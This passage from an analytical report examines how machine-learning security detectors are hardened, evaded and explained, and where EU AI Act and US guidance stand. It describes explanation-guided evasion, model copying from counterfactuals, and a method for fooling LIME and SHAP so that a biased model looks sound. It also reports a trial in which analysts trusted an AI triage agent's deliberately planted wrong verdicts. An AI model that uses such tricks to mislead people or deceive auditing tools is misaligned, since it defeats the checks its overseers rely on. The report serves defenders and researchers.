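
Analysts often deal with a noisy detection rule by adding an exclusion, which stops the rule from raising an alarm in a particular circumstance, such as when the backup program runs. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of handwritten detection rules. Contributors added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them only 304 times. An estimated 86.7 per cent of exclusions were still in force after three years.

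Each exclusion may be sensible when somebody adds it, but it can also give attackers a way in. Of the exclusions that named a file or folder, 64.1 per cent would apply to any program with the right filename, and an attacker can choose that filename without special privileges.

An organisation can add similar exclusions to a learned detector. Without its −*c* term, the toy malware detector catches malware padded with help text but also flags a harmless backup tool. If an analyst excludes every program with the backup tool's filename, an attacker can evade detection by giving malware that name, without adding any help text. Hardening has then indirectly made evasion easier. The study of SigmaHQ does not show how often attackers exploit exclusions, or how many an ordinary company has.

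Staff may also work around strict lockouts. If a hospital's staff log in 100,000 times a day and a detector blocks 0.1 per cent of harmless logins, it locks out staff 100 times a day, or 200 times if hardening doubles the rate. A nurse who urgently needs a patient's record might borrow a colleague's account. If that becomes a habit, the detector that monitors access to records can no longer identify who opened them.

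### Why an attacker would cause false alarms

An attacker may set off false alarms to keep analysts busy during a real attack, or beforehand to make them distrust the detector. The idea is older than machine-learning detectors. Axelsson notes that burglars were long advised to defeat electronic alarms in the daytime, when guards are used to false alarms.

An attacker needs fewer extra alarms to overwhelm a SOC when the detector is already noisy. Suppose the SOC can check 2,500 alarms a day. The ordinary detector raises 1,009, so the attacker has to add about 1,500 before any go unchecked. The hardened detector raises 2,009, so about 500 are enough.

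Hardening can also make false alarms easier to cause. Once the toy detector flags the backup tool, an attacker can trigger alarms by sending copies of that harmless program. Analysts who examine them will find nothing wrong and may trust the next alarm less.

Hardening does not always have this effect. If it leaves the false alarm rate unchanged and makes harmless inputs harder to push over the threshold, an attacker will find it harder to flood the SOC with false alarms. Tests of a hardened detector should include attacks that aim to cause false alarms as well as those that aim to hide malware.

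### Delay, retesting and downtime

Some hardening methods slow a detector down. Li's certificates for network traffic need 220 runs of a language model per record. If each run took a tenth of a second, doing them one after another would take 22 seconds. An analyst could wait that long, but equipment that protects a power line has to disconnect a fault within a fraction of a second. Doing the runs in parallel would save time but require more hardware.

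Every new version of a detector also needs testing. A team can run it alongside the old one for a few weeks and compare false alarms, but a plant that suffers one attack a year will learn almost nothing about missed attacks this way and would need simulated ones. If the detector can stop a pump or trip a breaker, engineers also have to test it with that equipment, perhaps during a planned shutdown.

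Finding enough cases can be the slowest part of testing a medical detector. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a new version misses fewer than 1 per cent of tumours, a manufacturer would need to test it on about 300 scans with tumours and find that it missed none. If 1 scan in 200 shows a tumour, the manufacturer would have to collect about 60,000 scans. Many of these can be old scans, unless the scanner is new.

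These burdens recur if the hardening needs frequent updates. Daily retraining weakened attacks prepared in advance in the network experiment by elShehaby and Matrawy, but a hospital could hardly repeat a full clinical test every day. Operators may have to choose between a model that changes too often to test properly and one that stays the same long enough for attackers to study it.

### Staged detection and separate thresholds

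In staged detection, a sensitive first detector passes its alarms to a second one, which filters them before they reach people. Suppose the second stage passes on 95 per cent of genuine alarms and 2 per cent of false ones. People would then see about 49 of the hardened detector's 2,009 alarms, of which 8 or 9 would be genuine.

Roelofs (2024) reports better results from a company with more than 50,000 employees, where a model that combined weak signals from many alerts found all 592 attacks with two false alarms. This is strong evidence that staging can reduce workload, though it comes from a single company. Staging can also make evasion easier, because an attacker who fools either stage stays hidden. The second stage should therefore use evidence that the attacker cannot easily change, such as records from another machine.

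Another option is to set one threshold for alerting a person and a higher one for automatic action. Without its −*c* term, the toy detector gives the backup tool a score of 5, a remote-management tool 6 and the original malware 8. If it alerts an analyst at 5 but quarantines programs only at 8, it still stops that malware at once. The two harmless tools keep running, though an analyst has to spend some time checking them.

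Research on intrusion detection supports the idea that an alarm need not trigger an immediate response. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every alarm is too costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, so it proposes waiting-time policies. It bases this proposal on a mathematical model, not a trial in a SOC.

Hospitals have tested the simpler change of adjusting the limits at which alarms sound. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review, describes an American study that adjusted heart-rate and breathing-rate limits by 15 per cent. The change reduced alarms that needed no action by 43 per cent without compromising patient safety. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, from a neonatal unit in Kenya, suggests that adjusting oxygen alarms could reduce them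 to fewer than ten a day, even in busy settings. It also cites analyses in which delaying alarms for longer did not compromise critical monitoring.

Neither result shows that the change would be safe against an attacker. If an alarm sounds only after 15 continuous seconds of abnormal readings, someone who can falsify the readings can keep it silent by inserting one normal value every 14 seconds.

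### Grouping alerts and limiting automatic responses

Grouping either combines related alerts or uses them to decide which alerts analysts should check first. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) scored each alert on five measures, including its severity and how many other alerts, and how many different kinds, affected the same machine at about the same time. They tested the method on eight datasets, setting the weights for each dataset using the other seven.

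In the dataset with the lowest share of real alerts, 44 were real and 9,142 were false. An analyst who checked only the top 10 per cent of the method's ranking would have found 43 of the real ones, compared with about 29 when sorting by severity alone. In another dataset, the analyst would have found 50 of the 51 real alerts, compared with about 8. If the method worked as well on the hardened detector's 2,009 alarms, analysts could find nearly all nine attacks by checking about 200 alarms a day, a fifth of the ordinary detector's workload.

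The best settings use activity from both before and after an alert, which can delay the ranking by 30 minutes. In CISA's test, the water utility had isolated all three computers within that time. Using only earlier alerts avoids the delay but makes the ranking less accurate. Only one of the eight datasets contained real company activity, and Uetz and colleagues did not measure analyst fatigue.

Attackers could also spread their actions over time or create decoys, for example by attacking a web server noisily while moving quietly through the rest of the network. Uetz and colleagues reply that decoys work equally well without the ranking. That may be too optimistic, because the method raises an alert's score when many other alerts affect the same machine, so a burst of decoys could rise to the top of the ranking.

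Better rules can reduce the number of alerts before anyone has to rank them. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that network detection rules caused significantly more work if they did not limit repeated alerts or distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Applying better design principles at a security operations center reduced the workload while maintaining coverage.

Limits on automatic response reduce the harm a false alarm can do. An organisation can protect its most critical machines with fixed rules, as Addington did, or make every automatic block expire after an hour. It can also cap automatic actions. If software may isolate only five machines an hour without approval, an attacker who triggers 500 false alarms can disconnect only five in the first hour. But the cap would also slow the response to ransomware that reaches 50 machines in that time, so someone on duty needs the authority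 to lift it.

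## Do explanations help defenders more than attackers?

Explanations help defenders most before a detector goes into use, when its developers can find and fix weaknesses that no attacker has seen yet. After that, their effect depends largely on who receives them. Detailed explanations can show an outsider how to evade the detector, and a convincing explanation for a wrong answer can keep staff from noticing the mistake.

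### Why people want reasons

An analyst who receives an alarm has to decide whether it is genuine, and a score alone is little help. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022) give the example of a port scan, in which an intruder tries many connections to find a way into a machine. If a detector flagged the traffic for its many short connections and few successful logins, that explanation would match what analysts know about port scans.

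An engineer at a water plant may want to know which sensor caused an alarm. In the earlier example of a small plant, an attacker falsified the flow reading, and the detector's squared errors were 0.09 for flow, 0.04 for pump speed and 0 for pressure. The engineer would rightly check the flow meter first because it had the largest error. But the largest error can mislead. In the power grid example, it belonged to the only correct reading.

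Developers use explanations to catch models that rely on accidental patterns in their training data. Melamed and Caruana (2023), in *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers*, imagine a detector that recognises a malicious script by its variable names. An attacker could evade it by renaming them. A developer who noticed this first could retrain the model to classify scripts by what they do. An explanation of Cylance's scores might have revealed how much they depended on text from a computer game.

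Some organisations also have to account for their decisions. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), in a different *SoK*, note that some laws require reasons for decisions, and that courts do not accept a model's output as evidence unless a forensic analyst can justify how it relates to the case.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes the view that clinicians do not need an in-depth explanation of every result if they are satisfied that the tool is accurate and reliable. This argument is reasonable for ordinary errors but weaker for evasion, because a good record on ordinary scans is little evidence of how the tool will perform on scans that someone has altered.

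### How feature attribution works

Feature attribution gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to the detector's output. The toy malware detector, which computes 3*a* + 2*b* − *c* and raises an alarm at 5 or more, can illustrate three common methods. The original malware has two tampering actions (*a* = 2), one attempt to hide (*b* = 1) and one piece of help text (*c* = 1), so it scores 7.

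The simplest method reports the gradient, which is (3, 2, −1) here. Calculating it directly requires access to the model's internals.

LIME needs only the detector's outputs. It makes many altered copies of the input, records the detector's score for each one, and looks for a simple weighted sum *g* that gives similar scores. In mathematical terms, it chooses *g* to minimise:

Σ *π*(*x*′) [*f*(*x*′) − *g*(*x*′)]² + Ω(*g*)

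Here *f* is the detector and each *x*′ is an altered copy. The weight *π* is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω penalizes complicated explanations. The toy detector is already a weighted sum, so LIME would recover roughly 3, 2 and −1. For a neural network, *g* is only an approximation that holds near one input.

SHAP also needs only outputs, but it compares the input with a typical one and divides the difference in score among the features. Suppose the average program has *a* = 1, *b* = 1 and *c* = 3, and so scores 2. The malware scores 5 points more. SHAP attributes 3 of those points to the extra tampering action, 2 to the missing help text, and none to *b*, which is the same in both programs.

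Dividing the points is harder when features interact. Suppose a different detector adds 4 points only if a program both tampers with other software and hides. If SHAP adds tampering first, tampering gets 0 points and hiding gets all 4. In the opposite order, tampering gets all 4. SHAP averages over all possible orders, so each feature gets 2.

### How counterfactual explanations work

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar input that would have received a different answer. For the toy malware, one counterfactual has one tampering action instead of two, which lowers the score from 7 to 4. Another has three more pieces of help text, which also lowers the score to 4.

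An analyst can use the first counterfactual to plan an investigation. If the alarm depends on a single tampering action, the analyst can check whether that action was part of a legitimate software update. For this reason, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* describes counterfactuals as particularly suitable for SOCs.

The attacker would prefer the second counterfactual, because it gives all the changes needed to evade the detector and leaves the malware working. The SHAP result is nearly as useful, since an attacker who learns that missing help text added 2 points to the score knows to add some. In a water plant, an engineer should check the sensor with the largest error, which is also the sensor that white-box concealment adjusts first.

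### Evasion guided by explanations

Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, measured how much attribution helps an attacker. They first ran ordinary evasion attacks on seven malware classifiers and a handwritten-digit classifier. On average, 36 per cent of the changes to individual features hurt the attack by pushing the model towards the correct answer.

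The researchers then used explanations to find the features that supported the correct answer, and the attacker changed only those. The table shows the accuracy of the malware classifiers. The first five used records of what each program did when it ran, and the last two used features of the program file.

| Classifier | No attack | Ordinary attack | Attack guided by explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
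| Neural network (behaviour) | 96% | 6% | 0% |
| Logistic regression (behaviour) | 95% | 22% | 0% |
| Random forest (behaviour) | 96% | 19% | 0% |
| Decision tree (behaviour) | 96% | 8% | 1% |
| Extra trees, similar to a random forest (behaviour) | 96% | 16% | 0% |
| LightGBM (file) | 97% | 56% | 27% |
| Deep neural network (file) | 93% | 12% | 12% |

Across all eight models, the explanations lowered accuracy by a further 13.4 percentage points on average. They helped most against LightGBM, which had resisted the ordinary attack best, and hardly at all against the deep neural network, which the ordinary attack had already defeated. Amich and Eshete attribute the near-total success on the behaviour records to their on-or-off features, since a single change can reverse each one.

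The experiment altered only features, not real files. An attacker can learn from an explanation which feature to change, but not whether it can be changed safely.

The attacker also did not need the defender to publish explanations. LIME and SHAP work by querying the detector, so anyone who can test as many files as they like can produce their own. Withholding explanations therefore does little against someone with a private copy of a commercial product. It matters much more when an attacker can make only a few queries, because each explanation replaces many of them.

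### Copying the model and exposing its training data

Suppose the toy detector returns only a verdict. An attacker could find out how much help text is enough by adding one piece at a time, and would succeed on the third attempt. If the detector also returned a counterfactual with its first verdict, the attacker could skip all three attempts.

Explanations can save an attacker many more queries when the model has many features. Cylance's product had about 7,000. If a model of that size were a weighted sum and returned only scores, an attacker would need about 7,000 queries to work out every weight, but a single explanation that listed the gradient would reveal them all. Cylance's model was a neural network, whose gradient differs from input to input, so copying it would take many explanations.

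Counterfactuals help attackers copy even complicated models, because they usually lie just across the boundary between two answers. Each one gives the attacker a labelled example where a copy is most likely to be wrong. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) used them in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* to build copies that closely matched the original models, even with few queries.

Explanations can also reveal information about the people in the training data. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who never queries the model, but collects counterfactuals that a system has given to various users and tries to infer whether a particular record was in the training data. At a hospital, a correct guess could reveal that someone had been a patient there.

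*Differentially Private Counterfactuals via Functional Mechanism* (2022) proposes a compromise based on differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what an output can reveal about any one person. It tests the resulting counterfactuals against model copying and attacks on privacy. Too much noise, however, would make a counterfactual too inaccurate to help the person who asked for it.

### How explanations can be fooled

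A faulty detector can be made to look sound. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited the fact that both methods test a model on artificially altered inputs, which often look different from real ones. A dishonest developer can train a second model to tell them apart. The combined system then works as follows:

*e*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) if *x* looks real, and *ψ*(*x*) otherwise

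Here *f* is the biased model that makes the actual decisions, and *ψ* is a harmless-looking model that supplies the output when the input seems to come from an explanation method. LIME and SHAP therefore mostly describe *ψ*.

The researchers built models that based every decision on one sensitive feature, such as race or gender, and then tried to hide this. In one example, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 and every other feature a weight of zero. After the attack, race had a weight of zero and an irrelevant feature had a weight of 0.42. The table shows how often the sensitive feature was no longer listed as the main reason when *ψ* used a single other feature.

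| Data | Hidden from LIME | Hidden from SHAP | Decisions that stayed the same in the SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Crime rates in communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Credit applications | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The last column shows a drawback of the SHAP attack. The combined system sometimes mistook a real input for an artificial one, so it did not always make the biased decision. The LIME attack left every decision unchanged.

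A supplier might use the same trick to hide that a malware detector ignores certain files, although Slack and colleagues did not test security products. This would not be evasion, because the attacker would need to control how the detector is built or installed. Checking a detector with more than one explanation method offers some protection. Systems designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, while those designed to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME.

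An outsider can also manipulate an explanation through the input. Slack and colleagues cite research in which invisible changes to an image completely altered the map of which parts had influenced the model. *Explainable but Vulnerable* (2025) examines attacks on explanations in cybersecurity, where analysts may rely on sound explanations when deciding how to act. An attacker who cannot avoid an alarm might still make the reasons for it look trivial, so that the analyst dismisses the alarm.

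Explanations can be unreliable even without an attacker. Bhusal and colleagues tested nine explanation methods on detectors for unusual log entries, malware and altered images. The methods often disagreed about which features mattered, and security experts who reviewed the results found them hard to use. Melamed and Caruana found a similar problem with a detector for malicious PowerShell scripts. A standard gradient method highlighted routine network settings at the start of a script instead of the later commands that downloaded and ran hidden code.

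### Do explanations improve decisions or only confidence?

Few security researchers have checked whether their explanations help anyone. Nadeem and colleagues found user studies in only 14 per cent of cases. More recent experiments give mixed results.

In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) asked 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students to judge simulated alerts with four kinds of explanation. Each person judged four alerts with each kind of explanation.

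| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Reported workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar with an optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

Counterfactuals improved accuracy more than a confidence bar did but required the most effort. Written reasons were the quickest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. The experiment did not include alerts without any explanation, so it shows only which kinds of explanation work better. It was also small, and Rajhans works for a company that sells security products.

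*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that suggests which information to look at and uses SHAP to show evidence for and against each kind of attack. It does not recommend an answer, so that people won't simply accept one. With its help, 13 people without SOC experience were 21 per cent more accurate and 24 per cent faster. Some of this improvement may have come from the suggestions about what to look at rather than from the explanations.

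A larger trial shows how an AI's reasons might help an attacker. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, studied 167 professional analysts who sorted emails that employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw a Microsoft AI agent's verdicts with a short reason for each, and a control group worked without the agent. Bono also added deliberate mistakes, including malicious emails that the agent called harmless, each with a plausible reason.

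| Agent's verdict | Analysts' response | With the agent | Without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | Also called it malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correct | Also called it harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious, wrong | Made the same mistake | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, wrong | Made the same mistake | 46% | 17% |

The agent made analysts better at recognising harmless emails but much worse at catching malicious emails that the agent had missed. Out of 100 such emails, analysts without the agent would catch 83 and analysts with it would catch only 54. The differences for emails that the agent flagged as malicious were not statistically significant.

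The trial does not show how much of this effect came from the reasons, because analysts always saw them alongside verdicts. Those analysts also received the most suspicious emails first, which may have made them less careful with the rest. The agent greatly increased the number of malicious emails that analysts found per minute, but Bono attributes about 83 per cent of that gain to sorting the queue and 17 per cent to the verdicts and reasons.

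Bono concludes that people do not need to review emails the agent labels harmless, since reviewers mostly agree with that label. Microsoft's product already closes those reports automatically. This saves time on ordinary mail, but it would let through the 54 disguised emails that analysts in the example would still have caught.

Medical studies are more numerous and somewhat more encouraging. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments. Diagnoses improved in 23 of 34 studies, but sometimes only slightly; in one, accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent. In another it rose from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent, but those clinicians had the AI's help as well as its explanations. Four studies found no significant change.

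*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* separated the effect of explanations from that of predictions by showing clinicians a model's predictions first and adding explanations later. The explanations did not significantly change how much the clinicians relied on the model or said they trusted it, although their confidence continued to rise. Some may have become more confident because they were doing the task for the third time.

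The security value of explanations depends on whether they help people reject wrong answers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which explanations improved clinicians' overall decisions when some recommendations were correct and others incorrect. But the same review links over-reliance to reassuring explanations and time pressure, both of which are common in a busy SOC. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that persuasive but wrong visual explanations can make clinicians overconfident. It recommends that models report their uncertainty and pass doubtful cases to an expert.

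### Does security require secrecy?

Cryptographers hold that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except a short key is public. By that standard, a detector that becomes useless once attackers learn the reasons for its decisions was never secure. The toy detector supports this view, because an attacker who guesses that help text lowers the score can evade it without knowing its formula.

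The comparison with cryptography has limits, however, because most detectors have no key, and every output reveals a little about how they work. A leaked detector is also harder to replace than a leaked key, and its replacement may have the same weaknesses. No known detector for malware or network attacks catches every disguised attack, so making attackers work harder is useful even when the detector is well designed.

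It is therefore reasonable for an operator to withhold detailed explanations from outsiders, but not to count on their staying secret. Before using a detector, the operator can test it against an attacker who has all its explanations. If the detector fails, its protection depends on secrecy, and the operator can add other defences. Too much secrecy also makes it harder for honest researchers to find flaws. Those who found the Cylance bypass had to reverse-engineer the product first.

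### Who should see the reasons, and when?

An organisation can give full explanations to its own analysts and only a general reason to outsiders. For example, an analyst might see that an email scored highly because of a particular link, while the sender learns only that the message broke a security policy. Nadeem and colleagues point out that some published designs don't separate these audiences, so an attacker could see explanations meant for defenders. The separation also fails if an intruder takes over an analyst's account, so detailed explanations need the same protection as other sensitive records.

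Medical claims are a harder case because honest and dishonest doctors receive the same refusals. If an insurer explains that a diagnosis does not justify a procedure, an honest doctor can correct a mistake, but a dishonest one learns which diagnosis to avoid next time. The insurer could ask for supporting records instead of naming the combination of codes that caused the refusal. That would reveal less, but it would also help honest doctors less.

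Query limits slow down anyone collecting explanations. A limit should be stricter for explanations than for verdicts, since one explanation can replace many ordinary queries. But limits on each user don't stop people from pooling what they have learned. The attacker in the study of counterfactuals and privacy, for example, collects explanations given to many different users.

Delaying an explanation can make it less useful to an attacker, especially if the operator retrains the detector in the meantime. However, retraining did not always defeat prepared attacks in elShehaby and Matrawy's experiment. Delay suits refused claims better than live alarms, because an analyst deciding whether to disconnect a machine needs the reasons immediately.

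### Simple models and hardened models

Some models need no separate explanation method because people can read them directly. A person reading the toy detector's formula can see that adding help text lowers the score, and can fix this before an attacker finds out. A reviewer with access to the complete model would also notice a second model like *ψ*, added to deceive an explanation method. Nadeem and colleagues recommend models that people can read directly where they work well enough.

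Khan, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) warn in *Explainable AI-based Intrusion Detection System for Industry 5.0* that simple models perform very poorly on data with many features. Bhusal and colleagues add that complex models often do better on raw data such as system logs. Someone who steals a simple model can also understand it as easily as its developers can, so it helps most when developers fix the weaknesses they can see.

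Hardening can make explanations less useful to attackers. Without its −*c* term, the toy detector ignores help text, so every counterfactual for the original malware involves removing some tampering or hiding. These counterfactuals still help an analyst, but they are no use to an attacker who can only add material. This also holds for other monotonic detectors, as long as the attacker's changes never lower a feature. An attacker who can rewrite the malware would still learn which parts to rewrite.

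Hardening may also make explanations clearer. Melamed and Caruana argue that poor explanations and adversarial examples have a common cause. A neural network can be very sensitive to changes that never occur in real data, largely because of its random initial weights. This sensitivity distorts explanations and gives attackers something to exploit. A network hardened against such changes should therefore give explanations that depend more on meaningful features.

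Melamed and Caruana train several networks on the same data, without hardening them, and keep the words on which the networks' gradients agree, after discarding those with unusually large gradients. On the PowerShell script, this picked out the commands that downloaded, decoded and ran the hidden code. They cite earlier work that trained robust models to obtain better explanations, but they did not test a hardened model themselves. They caution that a correct explanation does not mean a detector can resist adversarial examples.

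Other kinds of hardening may make explanations harder to produce. Gmail's file-type model, for instance, reads bytes that software has scrambled with a secret key, so it may be difficult to trace what influenced the model back to a particular byte in the original file.

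## What do laws and official guidance require?

The European Union's AI Act will require some detectors in critical infrastructure and medicine to resist evasion, starting no earlier than December 2027, but it does not set a measurable test for this. Guidance for industrial operators from the United States and its partners is voluntary. Neither the Act nor the guidance ranks robustness, transparency and usability, so suppliers and operators have to decide which to give up when the three conflict.

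### What the AI Act requires of a high-risk detector

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies its main safety requirements only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15, in the European Commission's online text, requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life.

The article treats accidents and attacks separately. A system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example by having a backup. It must also resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change its outputs by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the supplier must take measures against adversarial examples, which the article also calls model evasion. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) finds a similar distinction in machine learning research, where non-adversarial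 robustness often concerns shifts in the data, such as those a new scanner might cause.

It is unclear whether the rule covers people who are allowed to submit data. If a clinic is allowed to send a photograph of a mole to a hospital, a lawyer could argue that the clinic is not an unauthorised third party even if it has altered the pixels. The opposite reading, that the clinic is unauthorised because nobody permitted the alteration, seems closer to the rule's purpose.

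Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it contains no threat model, test method or minimum robust accuracy. Nolte and colleagues identify shortcomings in Article 15 and hope their analysis will inform those benchmarks and methods.

Article 13 partly makes up for the lack of a test. A supplier's instructions must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity at which it tested the system, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels. A supplier would arguably break this rule if it tested the toy malware detector against both a weak and a strong attacker but published only the better result.

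Article 13 also requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret their output. Suppliers must describe a system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so users may not get a reason for every alarm. The article does not require suppliers to explain anything to outsiders, so they can keep detailed reasons from attackers.

Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it safely. The supplier must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this focus on suppliers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. In a busy SOC, for example, the workload can contribute to the bias even if the manual warns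 about it.

None of the three articles sets a limit on false alarms. A utility could argue that its staff cannot effectively oversee a detector that raises thousands a day, but Article 14 contains no figure to support that argument.

### Which detectors count as high-risk?

The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act include safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under Recital 55 (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but create no duties of their own.

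An ordinary intrusion detector therefore falls outside this part of Annex III, even if it protects a power grid. Article 15 does not apply to it unless it qualifies as high-risk in some other way. The same is true of ordinary malware detectors, although the evidence of real evasion is strongest for them.

The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk gives draft examples of where the line falls:

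| AI system | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors a grid's communication network for intruders | No | It serves only cybersecurity and works separately from the systems that control the grid |
| Senses pressure in a water supply | Yes | It is a safety component in the supply of drinking water |
| Finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, such as shutdowns | Yes | It supports critical functions |
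| Finds anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No | It only adds to the information behind a person's decision |
| Warns a grid control centre of likely outages | No | It is one precaution among several and cannot act by itself |
| Uses cameras or radar to guard a site's perimeter | Yes | It directly protects the infrastructure |

The same grid anomaly detector could fall on either side of this line, depending on how its operator intends to use it. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, lists detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm as a safety function. A water-plant detector that staff rely on to prevent an overflow would probably qualify. If the tank also had an independent float switch, the operator could argue that the detector was only an extra precaution.

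The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with final authority. The Commission published the draft for comment on 19 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

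In July, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to clarify that a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. It also confirmed that an AI system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. A security tool that can automatically stop a pump might qualify, since it would no longer serve only cybersecurity.

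Medical devices can also become high-risk under a separate rule, because the EU's medical device regulations are among the product laws listed in Annex I of the AI Act. Article 15 will cover a model that reads scans if the model is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an independent assessment.

### When do these rules apply?

Articles 13 to 15 do not apply yet. The July amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. For AI covered by the product laws in Annex I, including medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they delayed the articles because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

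Many older systems will remain exempt from Article 15. If a company first sells a water-pressure monitor in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model after December without meeting the article's requirements. A significant change to the design would end the exemption, which could discourage suppliers from hardening old detectors, although routine retraining might not count as a significant change. Suppliers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed, which could affect some city-owned utilities.

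A high-risk system will also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it meets the relevant conditions of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets cybersecurity rules for products with digital elements. The July amendment repeated this rule from that law in the AI Act to make it easier to find. How well the rule protects against evasion will depend on whether assessors treat a model's mistakes as a security flaw. The *Cyber Resilience Act* may also cover intrusion detectors that fall outside Article 15, because software is a digital product.

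For medical devices, the Commission may limit the requirements of Article 15 where medical device law already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements it will limit.

### The 2025 principles for operational technology

The principles that CISA, Australia's cyber agency and their partners published in December 2025 are advice for operators of industrial systems, not law. They cover four matters that affect detectors:

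- **Explanations:** Operators should ask for clear documentation of how an AI system reaches its outputs, and use models that people can understand where possible. The agencies consider it an open question whether current explanation tools are good enough for OT.
- **Oversight:** Operators should limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. The agencies add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".
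- **Testing:** Operators should test a system on dedicated test equipment first, then on realistic systems that are not in production, and only then in the plant.
- **Fallback:** Operators should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and should set thresholds for doing so when the AI performs badly.

The fallback advice works better for ordinary failures than for evasion. If false readings keep a detector from raising an alarm, its output looks normal and may not cross any threshold. An attacker could also deliberately push the plant into fallback by causing many false alarms.

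The agencies also tell operators to find out how a system's false alarms compare with the base rate of real events. In their example of an AI system that predicts generator failures, false alarms must be rare, though the agencies do not say how rare, and must come with enough context for staff to act on them.

The agencies say little about evasion. They recommend adding adversarial inputs to threat models, consulting MITRE's ATLAS catalogue and regularly having experts test the system by attacking it, but they do not specify how resistant the system should be. They also note that international technical standards for AI mostly concern IT rather than OT, so an operator who wants a stricter test cannot simply adopt one from them.

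An operator can make some of this advice binding by writing it into a purchase contract. The agencies suggest requiring suppliers to describe the AI features in their products, disclose signs that the AI can act improperly, and let the operator switch those features off. A utility could add its own requirement, such as a test against an attacker who knows how the detector works.

### NIST's planned profile and the White House order

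NIST is preparing more specific advice, the *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*. In the April 2026 concept note, Sheh and Stanley write that the profile will emphasise a heightened need for adversarial robustness throughout an AI system's life. It will also cover explainability, safe failure and the trade-offs between AI techniques, and suggest measurable steps. NIST's *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* page, last updated on 7 April 2026, offers only the concept note and an invitation to join a discussion group. The note contains no test that an operator could use now.

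President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026. The order directs federal agencies to prioritize defending government systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security must also issue binding directives and guidance that make AI security tools easier to obtain, according to the Rural Health Information Hub's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The intended users include rural hospitals and local utilities. Such directives bind federal civilian agencies, not private operators.

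Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) report in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* that the order gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for how developers of the most advanced models deal with the government before releasing them. The order disclaims any authority to require licences for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

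The order therefore does not require a hospital or utility to harden its detectors. But if it succeeds in spreading AI security tools, more small organisations will depend on detectors that attackers may try to evade.

### Medical devices in the United States

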